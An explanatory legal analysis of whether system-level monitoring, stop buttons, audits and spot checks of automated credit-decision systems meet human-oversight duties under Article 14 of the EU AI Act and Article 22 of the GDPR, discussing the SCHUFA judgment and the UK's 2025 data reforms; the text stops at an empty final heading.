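# Whether system-level oversight can satisfy legal requirements for human involvement

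## What is the difference between supervising a system and reviewing a decision?

Automated decision-making uses software to make decisions that people once made, such as who gets a loan, a welfare payment or a job interview. Many laws require some human involvement in such decisions, particularly where they affect a person's livelihood or rights. That involvement can take two forms. In case-by-case review, a person examines each decision, or each decision of a defined kind, before it takes effect. In system-level oversight, people monitor the system as a whole, audit it, change its settings or stop it, but individual decisions go out without anyone reading them first.

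Organisations tend to choose system-level oversight when a system makes decisions too often or too fast for people to review each one. Whether that choice meets legal requirements depends partly on which law applies.

Two European Union laws supply most of the rules. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI systems as products. It governs how companies put them on the market and how organisations use them, and its Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems, the category with the strictest requirements for permitted uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights, including protection under Article 22 against certain decisions made by a machine alone. The AI Act leaves those rights intact, so one business may have to satisfy both laws. The two laws also assign duties to different parties. *Article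 3* of the AI Act defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority for more than private purposes. The GDPR places its main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A bank that buys scoring software is normally a deployer and a controller, while the vendor is the provider. A bank that builds its own software is provider, deployer and controller.

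The GDPR already applies to that bank, but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. The National Law Review includes credit assessment in that group. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the amendment took effect.

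### Volume and speed

Suppose a lender runs a system that decides 50,000 loan applications a day, and a proper review of one application takes ten minutes. Reviewing every application would take 500,000 minutes, or about 8,333 hours, each day. If each reviewer works seven hours a day, the lender would need about 1,190 reviewers, plus more to cover holidays.

That is expensive but possible, and the lender could reduce the cost in several ways. It could review only refusals. If the system refuses one applicant in five, that leaves 10,000 files a day, which is work for about 238 people. It could also limit each review to one minute and cover all 50,000 files with 119 people, though a reviewer probably can't do much in a minute beyond agreeing with the system. Or it could check a sample. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions,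 accepts in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that reviewing every decision in real time is often impractical at high volume and that sampling is the usual substitute. But the EDPS also points out that sampled decisions are reviewed after they have taken effect, and that an error in a file outside the sample may never be found.

Card payments pose a different problem from the loans, where review is possible but costly. A shop's terminal requests approval and receives an answer in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for anyone even to read the transaction, however many people the card issuer hires. The issuer could hold a few suspicious payments for a person to review, but those payments would no longer go through immediately at the till. Reviewing every payment before it takes effect is physically impossible unless the service changes.

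The distinction matters because defenders of system-level oversight often argue that nobody could possibly review every decision. That is true of the payments, but people could review the loans, since a regulator can tell the lender to hire, to take an extra day, or to decide fewer cases by machine. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, makes roughly this argument in *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle. He says that for some systems built to run huge numbers of processes quickly, real oversight may mean losing efficiency.

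### Why the law may treat loans and payments differently

The law may well be more lenient with the payments, though the impossibility of reviewing them is not the main reason.

The AI Act classifies systems by their purpose. *Recital 58*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats systems that evaluate creditworthiness as high-risk because they determine access to money, housing, electricity and telephone service, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. It excludes systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services. A system that screens card payments for fraud would probably qualify for this exclusion, in which case Article 14 would not apply. The law firm William Fry, commenting on the Commission's draft guidelines, notes that the exclusion has no equivalent for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so detecting fraud does not exempt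 a system in every context.

The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* follow the same logic, classifying lending systems by the type of credit rather than by how fast they run. A system that scores a person's payment behaviour and income is high-risk even if it only supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. A system used solely to extend margin credit, which lets clients borrow against securities they already own, is outside that category because the Commission does not regard such credit as an essential service.

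Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect the person in a similarly significant way. *GDPR Recital 71* and the European Commission's guidance for businesses both give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A declined card payment is usually less serious because the customer can try again or use another card, although it can strand a traveller who has only one. Even when a decision is significant, *GDPR Recitals* allows it to be automated if a statute expressly authorises this, for example for fraud monitoring.

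None of these distinctions depends on how fast a system works. A lender that answers applicants instantly is still scoring credit, and a fraud check is still a fraud check if it takes an hour. Speed alone does not take a system out of the rules, but it can affect what kind of oversight is sensible for a high-risk system, because Article 14 ties the measures to risk, autonomy and context of use.

### Gates and switches

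Ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019 distinguish three models of human involvement. As Wojdyło explains in *In Principle*, a human "in the loop" takes an active part in each process, a human "on the loop" monitors a process that runs by itself, and a human "in command" supervises the system at a high level and decides when and how to use it. His example of the "in command" model is a system that decides employees' pay rises. The overseer checks only that the overall results keep to a set level of parity and does not review individual rises.

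In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the image of a loop hides what matters, which is what would happen if the person did nothing. They call human involvement constitutive when the process cannot produce a decision without it, and corrective when the system produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them.

The lender could send each refusal letter only after a clerk clicks "approve", or it could send the letters at six in the evening unless a clerk objects. The clerk is a gate in the first arrangement and a switch in the second. The clerk, the screen and the file may be identical in both, but if all the clerks are ill one day, the first arrangement sends no letters and the second sends all of them. An older and influential scale of automation puts the two on neighbouring steps, with the second giving the machine slightly more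 authority. Baum and Laux object that the person's role changes in kind between those steps.

A supervisor who watches carefully all day and never intervenes has therefore made no causal difference to any of that day's decisions. Baum and Laux think the watching still serves a purpose, because the supervisor would have resisted a defective decision, and they think much of good oversight consists of this readiness. But an applicant who asked which person took part in the refusal would be told that no one did.

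Corrective involvement comes in three kinds, which differ in when the person acts:

- During operation ("synchronous"), the person monitors the system as it runs and can step in at once.
- After the fact ("asynchronous"), the person looks back over logs or results at intervals and corrects how the system will behave from then on.
- In advance ("anticipatory"), the person sets limits within which the system will later decide, and can revise them in the light of experience. A choice that no one can revisit during the system's life counts as design, not as oversight.

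Only involvement during operation can change an individual decision. A person is involved during operation if they can act before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. If the lender holds each day's decisions overnight and a person reviews the batch before release, Baum and Laux count this as involvement during operation, with a delay. This arrangement works for loans but not for card payments, which are too fast. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct the braking as it happens, though someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

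The common tools of system-level oversight fit into this scheme as follows, with a compulsory sign-off added for comparison.

| Tool | Kind of involvement | One loan decision not yet sent | One card payment under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory sign-off | Constitutive | Nothing goes out without it | Not feasible in the time |
| Live dashboard with power to override | Corrective, during operation | Can change it, if the person spots it | Too late for this payment |
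| Stop button | Corrective, during operation | Holds it back with all the others | Blocks later payments only |
| Weekly audit | Corrective, after the fact | No effect; may improve later decisions | No effect; may improve later decisions |
| Setting the score threshold | Corrective, in advance | Moves the line for everyone; nobody looks at this case | Same |

The dashboard is one of the tools that can change a single decision, but what a person can do with it depends on what the screen shows. If a chart shows the approval rate dropping from 60% to 40% within an hour, the person has good reason to halt the system, but the chart doesn't show that one applicant's income is missing a digit. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that a person cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at a more general level whether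 its decisions look acceptable.

The stop button is imprecise in a different way. Pressing it blocks a wrong refusal but also thousands of correct approvals, and the person who presses it has considered none of these decisions. It does even less for the payments, because the payment that prompted the alarm has already gone through.

An audit can lead to a remedy. If the lender's auditors find on Friday that the system misread Tuesday's payslips, the lender can write to the applicants and decide again. But that is a second decision, which the lender must choose to make or a legal right must compel. By itself, the audit only changes what the system does next week. Setting the threshold is even further removed from individual applicants. Raising the minimum score from 600 to 620 is a human choice that may determine the outcome for several hundred applicants a day, but the person who makes it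 has not seen any of their files.

### A gate can fail too

None of this makes the gate the better safeguard, because a person who must approve every decision can do so without thinking. The main reason is automation bias, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) defines as the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act uses the term and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias. Training and experience do not remove it. EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the radiologists' accuracy, whatever their level of experience. The lender's 119 reviewers would be working under worse conditions, with a minute for each file.

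Baum and Laux therefore distinguish a person's position from their fitness for it. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene where needed to substantially reduce its risks. A clerk who clicks "approve" all day does not meet this definition just because the process can't run without them. The same person can hold both roles, but this is awkward because the clerk would be overseeing a process they are part of. If a lender has to give both roles to one person, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level who reviews patterns across many decisions.

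They also argue that Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, requires a gate, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires a switch with a prepared person at it. In their view, a well-run switch may protect people better than a gate that someone operates by reflex. This is hard to dispute when good oversight is compared with bad review, but it is less clear that such oversight helps the individual applicant. A lender could catch most of its system's faults within the hour, and an applicant whose income was recorded with a digit missing would still have a refusal that nobody had read.

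## Does Article 14 of the AI Act require a person to review each decision?

Article 14 does not generally require a person to review each decision. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which they can often do without reading each output. The article expressly requires a check of individual results only for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. For other high-risk systems, including the lender's, a person must review each decision only if the risks call for it or the provider's instructions prescribe it. However, some of the wording suggests a stricter duty, and a lender that relied only on a dashboard and a stop button would probably not comply.

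### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 places the duty mainly on the provider. Under paragraph 1, the provider must design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, meaning throughout its working life. The paragraph does not mention the moment before a particular decision takes effect.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from the system's intended use or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies especially to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Because oversight is meant to address errors that testing missed, a provider can't satisfy the duty by showing that it tested its model well.

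Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In loan software, the provider might build in a control that holds back a decision letter, or specify that a credit officer must read every mortgage refusal.

Under paragraph 4 in the European Commission's current text, the provider must supply the system so that the people who oversee it have five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the right-hand column are not part of the law.

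| Art. 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | For example, at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that scores are unreliable for people with irregular income; see approval rates hour by hour |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Train on cases that contain deliberate errors |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 590 means and which facts produced it |
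| (d) | Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Take an unusual application out of the system; turn a refusal into an approval |
| (e) | Intervene in the operation or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Stop all scoring and hold the queue |

A person could have all five abilities and still leave most files unopened.

Paragraph 5, by contrast, covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a gate, because the deployer cannot act on the match without both confirmations. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national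 law considers it disproportionate.

According to Recital 73, the Act singles out these systems because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person. The recital also describes oversight in general terms that suit supervision of a whole system. People should be able to oversee how a system functions, ensure that it is used as intended and address its impacts over its life cycle. Where appropriate, the system should also have mechanisms that help the overseer decide if, when and how to intervene. An overseer who had to act on every output would have little need for help deciding whether to intervene.

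### What the deployer has to do

A well-designed control is useless without a suitable person to operate it, so Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for the operating side of oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises this as a duty to assign the work to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. Authority probably matters most when the system is fast. If the lender's night-shift analyst can see that something is wrong but has to wait until nine for a manager's permission to halt the system, the lender has assigned the analyst to monitor the system without the authority needed to oversee it.

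According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, Article 26 also requires the deployer to operate the system according to its instructions, implement the oversight measures, ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. The article also requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation, but treats this duty as fulfilled if the deployer is a bank that complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law.

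The duty to follow instructions can still require a person to review each decision. If a vendor finds in its risk assessment that its scoring model is too error-prone to refuse people unsupervised, it may write into the instructions that a credit officer must approve every refusal. A lender that buys the software then has to staff those approvals, although Article 14 contains no such rule for credit scoring. But vendors have a commercial reason to write less demanding instructions, since customers who want 50,000 decisions a day won't want to hire 238 reviewers. The test in paragraph 3 is the main legal check on that incentive.

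### The case for system-level oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to *enable* people to monitor, override and stop the system, but does not require them to do any of these things for each output. Bauer likewise reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. His reading fits the text but carries no special authority, since he runs a compliance consultancy and makes the remark while developing an economic model of liability. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, takes a similar view of oversight in general, telling Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that at its most basic it means a person can intervene or overrule, which includes adjusting risk settings.

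Two details support this reading. Paragraph 3 refers to a system's level of autonomy, and there would be little point in adjusting oversight to autonomy if a person had to approve every output. Point (b) of paragraph 4 mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions people make. The phrase implies that the article also covers systems whose output takes effect without a human decision.

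The two-person rule in paragraph 5 expressly requires verification of individual results for remote biometric identification. The legislature introduced this duty with the words "in addition", which suggests that the ordinary measures under paragraph 3 do not already include verification of every result. If they did, paragraph 5 would add only a second verifier, and the drafters could have said that much more simply.

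This is a good argument against a general duty of review, but it does not rule out a duty of review for some systems. Paragraph 3 requires measures commensurate with the risk, and for some systems that may mean a person has to check each output. A system that proposes insulin doses is a fairly clear example, because a wrong dose can kill a patient before any monitoring of averages reveals the problem.

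### Overriding "in any particular situation"

The stricter reading starts from point (d) of paragraph 4, which requires that overseers be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A lender that offers credit at an online checkout, for example, may answer within a second. A shopper who is refused gets the answer, and may have left the site, before anyone could review the application. On this reading, the overseer was never able to override the refusal, so the provider would have to slow the system down or keep it off the market.

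The word "reverse" weakens this reading. An output must exist before anyone can reverse it, so the provision seems to allow outputs to go out first and be corrected later. The lender can write to the shopper the next day and offer the credit after all. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves further room for oversight without review of each decision. A lender can also exercise the power not to use the system by deciding in advance, for instance, to send all applicants with foreign income to a credit officer.

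But the strict reading is partly right. The legislature can't have meant a purely formal power to override when it required effective oversight. If the lender's staff can change any of the day's 50,000 decisions but can't tell which ones need changing, their power is close to worthless for the applicant whose income is missing a digit. Paragraph 2 makes protecting fundamental rights part of the aim of oversight, and an individual's rights can be violated even when overall approval rates look normal.

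The most plausible reading of Article 14 is that nobody has to review every decision, but overseers must be able to reach any given decision and have some way to find the ones that need attention. That could mean automatic flags for improbable data, a search function that opens a single file, staff with time to review flagged cases, and a way to change the result. How much of this a provider must supply depends on the stakes and on how easily the lender can undo a mistake. If a mistake can't be undone, someone must be able to intervene before the output takes effect.

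### What a stop button does

Point (e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. This power applies to the running of the system and has no effect on what the system has already done.

Suppose the lender's system runs around the clock and decides 50,000 applications a day, or about 2,080 an hour. At 10:00 a software update makes it misread payslips, and at 10:45 an analyst notices and stops it. By then the system has issued roughly 1,560 decisions, and stopping it changes none of them. To correct them, the lender has to identify the affected applicants and decide again, which requires the ability to reverse outputs described in point (d). That part of point (d) would be redundant if a stop button were enough.

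The lender can hold its letters until the evening. An analyst who stops the system at 10:45 can then still catch every wrong letter from that morning, as long as the button stops the mailing as well as the scoring.

The meaning of "safe state" depends on the system. Stopping a factory robot usually makes it safe, but stopping a lending system leaves applicants waiting, and one of them may lose a house because the mortgage offer came too late. Refusing everyone in the queue would be worse. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, calls for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and a business continuity plan to restore the process. For the lender, the sensible plan is probably to hold the queue and have credit officers take the urgent cases.

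The overseer can use the stop button, and Article 26 also requires the deployer to suspend use of a system when it has good reason to think the system endangers people's rights. A lender in that position must suspend use even if it would miss that day's sales targets.

### Which arrangements would satisfy Article 14?

Suppose the lender's staff watch a chart of approval rates, can halt the system and audit a sample of decisions each week. They can monitor and stop the system, but they cannot change an individual refusal, which is hard to reconcile with point (d). The lender would have trouble arguing that the power to do so was inappropriate or disproportionate, because changing a refusal takes little effort and matters a great deal to the applicant.

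If the lender adds the flags, the search function and a few credit officers with authority to change results, it has a good case for compliance, even though nobody reads most files. Holding the letters until evening would strengthen that case.

Having 119 people click through every application at one minute each may do less to satisfy Article 14, because that pace leaves them little time to interpret the output, as point (c) requires.

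Article 14 imposes duties on companies but gives the applicant no right to invoke. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, but an applicant who wants a person to look at the refusal has to turn to data protection law.

### Guidelines and standards

There is little official guidance on these questions so far. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers of these systems, which could settle whether monitoring can replace approval. The existing draft is also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission released the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after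 delays*). The Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

Under the draft, a lender can't avoid Article 14 by putting a clerk at the end of the process. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an article on a legal blog, quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Article 14 may not apply if the lender's software is simple enough, because the Act covers only AI systems, which infer from their input how to generate an output. As the European Commission points out, not every automated decision-making system meets that definition.

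AESIA goes much further than the Commission and largely supports case-by-case review. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even if the volume is high. It does not favour after-the-fact oversight, because damage to someone's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

One of AESIA's two running examples is an automatic system for granting aid to families. AESIA says a public official should validate each amount, partly because the decision has a large impact and partly because the system only makes proposals and nothing requires an immediate answer. Most of this reasoning also applies to an ordinary loan, which is important to the applicant and can usually wait a day, but it applies less well to the online checkout. This is only a recommendation, however, and AESIA leaves the deployer to determine the level of autonomy. It also concedes that high volume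 often makes it impossible to intervene in every action, but it doesn't explain what the operator of a high-risk system should do then.

European standards may eventually matter more than either document. Once the EU's *Official Journal* has listed a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. In its December 2025 guide, AESIA expected a single standard to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, but oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published the English draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

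The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggests that the drafters think mostly in terms of system-level oversight. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, interventions triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring, with no separate category for approval of each decision. It also lists a "reaction timeframe" and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible under risk management, which suggests that the drafters don't think a system too fast for intervention automatically breaches Article 14. For remote biometric identification, however, a clause covers technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs, so the software would enforce the human check.

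The draft also has one clause for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and a separate clause for bringing the system to a safe state. This supports the view that a stop button can't replace the power to change an individual result.

If the final standard keeps these categories, it will be hard to reconcile with AESIA's advice, since retrospective review is close to what the agency discourages. Only the standard would carry the legal presumption, and AESIA has said it will update its guide as the standards develop.

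### When the duties apply

The missing standards are one reason none of this binds the lender yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

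The EU legislature responded by postponing the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the *Official Journal* on 24 July 2026, confirmed the dates that member states' governments had proposed. The lender's date, 2 December 2027, also applies to the other sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and remote biometric identification. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, which already fall under EU safety law.

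Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. The design duty in Article 14 (Section 2) and the staffing duty in Article 26 (Section 3) therefore start at the same time. The amendment changed the timetable but apparently not the substance of Article 14. The European Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the amendment altered, and none are in that article.

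Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission's draft guidelines gave that date as 2 August 2026, but the amending law came later and may have moved it along with the others. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. Private lenders have no such deadline, and one could in principle use an unchanged scoring model for years without becoming subject to Article 14. In practice, lenders tend to rebuild their models as the economy changes, and the dispute will then be about which changes are significant.

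### Why compliance is hard to test

Even with a date and a standard, a regulator has to find out whether a given lender's oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible tests ranging from checklists to experiments. It is a short position paper with no data of its own, but it identifies the difficulty well.

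A checklist turns the article into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is easy to do but establishes very little, because a system can have a stop button even if nobody on duty would know when to press it. Longer lists don't solve the problem, because there is always another item to add, such as the skills an overseer needs or the number of hours a person can usefully watch a screen.

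In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it requires expertise in running such studies, and the results may not apply in other settings. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat a test, for example whether to do so after every software update or change of staff.

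Some requirements are hard to test with either method. An auditor can count how many misread payslips an overseer caught because each payslip has a correct reading. Whether a refusal was unfair often has no single right answer, since fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Awareness of one's own bias is a state of mind, which is difficult to define for a test and even harder to measure. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company can always argue in hindsight that its approach was the best possible. The uncertainty also hurts companies that want to comply, especially small ones that can't afford a compliance department.

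They suggest combining the methods, using an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result. AESIA's guide proposes such an experiment, a "forced error" mode in which the system makes deliberate mistakes and the operator records whether staff notice. The agency would allow this only in test environments, since planting errors in a live system could cause real ones. The draft standard also has a clause on testing for automation bias.

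For system-level oversight, the result of such a test depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. Suppose the lender normally approves 80% of its 50,000 daily applications, and the tester plants 100 wrongful refusals. The approval rate falls from 80% to 79.8%, and a person watching the chart has no reason to react. Article 14 does not specify whether the overseer must be able to catch such errors.

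## Can monitoring or spot checks stop a decision from counting as solely automated?

Monitoring and spot checks usually cannot stop a decision from counting as solely automated. Under data protection law, a decision is solely automated unless a person who could have changed it considered that case before the decision took effect. Someone who monitors a system does not consider individual cases, and a spot check covers only the cases in the sample. If the lender's system wrongly refuses 100 people in a day and nobody opens their files, all 100 refusals are solely automated, even if staff closely watched the approval rate.

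The UK rejects spot checks most explicitly, but only in draft guidance. In the EU, the rejection follows from a short legal text, non-binding guidelines and a judgment about a slightly different problem.

### The three elements of Article 22(1)

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The leading judgment on it, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), comes from the EU's Court of Justice and usually goes by the name of the company involved, SCHUFA. According to the Court, Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are all met:

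- There is a decision about a person. The GDPR does not define "decision".
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan.
- The decision has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The lender's refusals clearly meet the first and third conditions, since the automatic refusal of online credit is the GDPR's own example. The wording doesn't limit legal effects to harmful ones, so an approval that leads to a loan contract probably also meets the third condition. The dispute is about the second condition, particularly the word "solely".

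Although Article 22(1) is phrased as a right, the Court held that it lays down a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A lender therefore cannot comply just by automating every decision and dealing with the applicants who complain, as it could if Article 22(1) were only a right to object. Before it sends the first letter, it must know that a person is involved in each significant decision or that an exception in Article 22(2) applies, such as the applicant's explicit consent. An audit done after the letters go out does not meet this requirement.

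### The test in the 2018 guidelines

The fullest official interpretation for the EU is in guidelines that the national data protection authorities finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight of the decision must be meaningful, not just a token gesture. Whoever carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

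The analyst at the lender's dashboard may have the required authority and competence, but fails the test because they see approval rates and error counts and have not considered any applicant's data. A clerk who opens every file and clicks "approve" also fails, because the clicking has no influence on the result. In the guidelines, "oversight" refers to oversight of the decision, not of the system that produces it.

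The guidelines also accept that routine human involvement can be impractical or impossible when there is too much data, such as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. However, they make this point when discussing the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. High volume may help to justify a solely automated decision, but it doesn't make the decision less automated, and a lender that argues that nobody could read 50,000 applications a day has more or less conceded that no human was involved in them.

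An organisation that has to assess the risks of its data processing should also record how far people are involved in its decisions and at what stage. For the dashboard, an accurate entry would be that staff can intervene but normally don't see individual cases.

The guidelines don't mention dashboards or sampling by name, and they don't bind courts. They also don't settle whether a decision counts as solely automated when a person makes the final decision but nearly always follows the system's output. The SCHUFA case concerned a similar situation.

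### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells its clients how creditworthy consumers are. It gives each consumer a score for the probability of some future behaviour, such as repaying a loan. To calculate the score, SCHUFA places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as that group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed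 to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

If SCHUFA was right, it owed OQ no explanation because it had made no automated decision, and the lender could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The Court regarded this as a gap in legal protection. It also saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another act on it.

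Nobody disputed that a machine had produced the score. The Court found the effect on OQ significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that treating a score as a decision was less obvious, but the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It held that when a third party draws strongly on a score to decide whether to enter into a contract, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies.

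### What SCHUFA means for the person at the end of the chain

The Court found that the decision took place when SCHUFA's software calculated the score, with no person involved. It therefore did not need to examine whether a bank employee had read OQ's application, or how carefully. A clerk who signs the refusal afterwards is too late to take part in that decision. This is a serious obstacle for any organisation that puts a person at the end of an automated process mainly to avoid Article 22.

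The judgment's reach beyond credit agencies is less clear. The Court based its concern about circumvention on a situation with three parties, whereas the lender in our example calculates its own scores. The lender has the data and can explain the result, so its applicants are not left without an explanation in the same way OQ was. But the Court also relied on the "determining role" of the score, and a score can play that role just as easily inside one company.

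The phrase "in almost all cases" creates a further difficulty because the Court measures how often a bad score leads to a refusal, and that rate can be the same whether or not reviewers consider each case. Suppose the lender employs 238 credit officers to review its 10,000 daily refusals properly, and they overturn 30. The officers have followed the system 99.7% of the time, but they may be agreeing without thinking, or the system may usually be right. Under the 2018 guidelines, a reviewer who considers a case and then agrees with the machine has still been involved.

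Read literally, then, SCHUFA could mean that an accurate system's scores stay within Article 22 however carefully people review them. The Court probably would not go that far for a single company, because that would leave a lender worse off for having a better model. But a lender with such a high rate of agreement should expect to have to prove that its officers genuinely review its decisions. Monitoring can help to show this by recording how long officers spend on a file, which documents they open and whether they catch planted errors. In 2019 the UK regulator was already advising that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

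A lender that monitors decisions only through a dashboard is in a much weaker position than the bank in SCHUFA, because it has no person at the final step whose influence a court could examine.

### The UK's new definition

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, according to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now works as follows:

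- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.
- Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data, or that rely on a new legal basis for certain pre-approved public interests.
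- Article 22C requires safeguards, including human intervention on request, for every significant decision that is solely automated, whatever kind of personal data it uses.
- Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A UK lender that uses ordinary financial data no longer needs an exception to refuse people automatically, but it must provide the safeguards. It therefore has less reason than an EU lender to claim that monitoring amounts to involvement.

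The words "in the taking of the decision" count against both monitoring and audits. A provision in the rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), strengthens the point. The provision, which the same Act amended, refers to meaningful human involvement in "the taking or reconsideration" of a decision. Parliament evidently regarded reconsidering a decision as separate from taking it, and Article 22A refers only to taking it.

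The other provision covers the intelligence services. According to the official explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025*, a decision in that field is entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A supervisor with a live dashboard and an override might well provide enough human involvement under that test without intervening in any case. Parliament put both tests in the same section of the Act but applied the looser one only to the intelligence services, so it is hard to argue that a lender needs only an opportunity to intervene.

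With Parliament's approval, ministers could still make regulations under Article 22D declaring that some form of system-level oversight is enough for a certain type of decision. According to the explanatory notes, the power is needed to keep up with emerging technologies.

### The regulator's draft guidance

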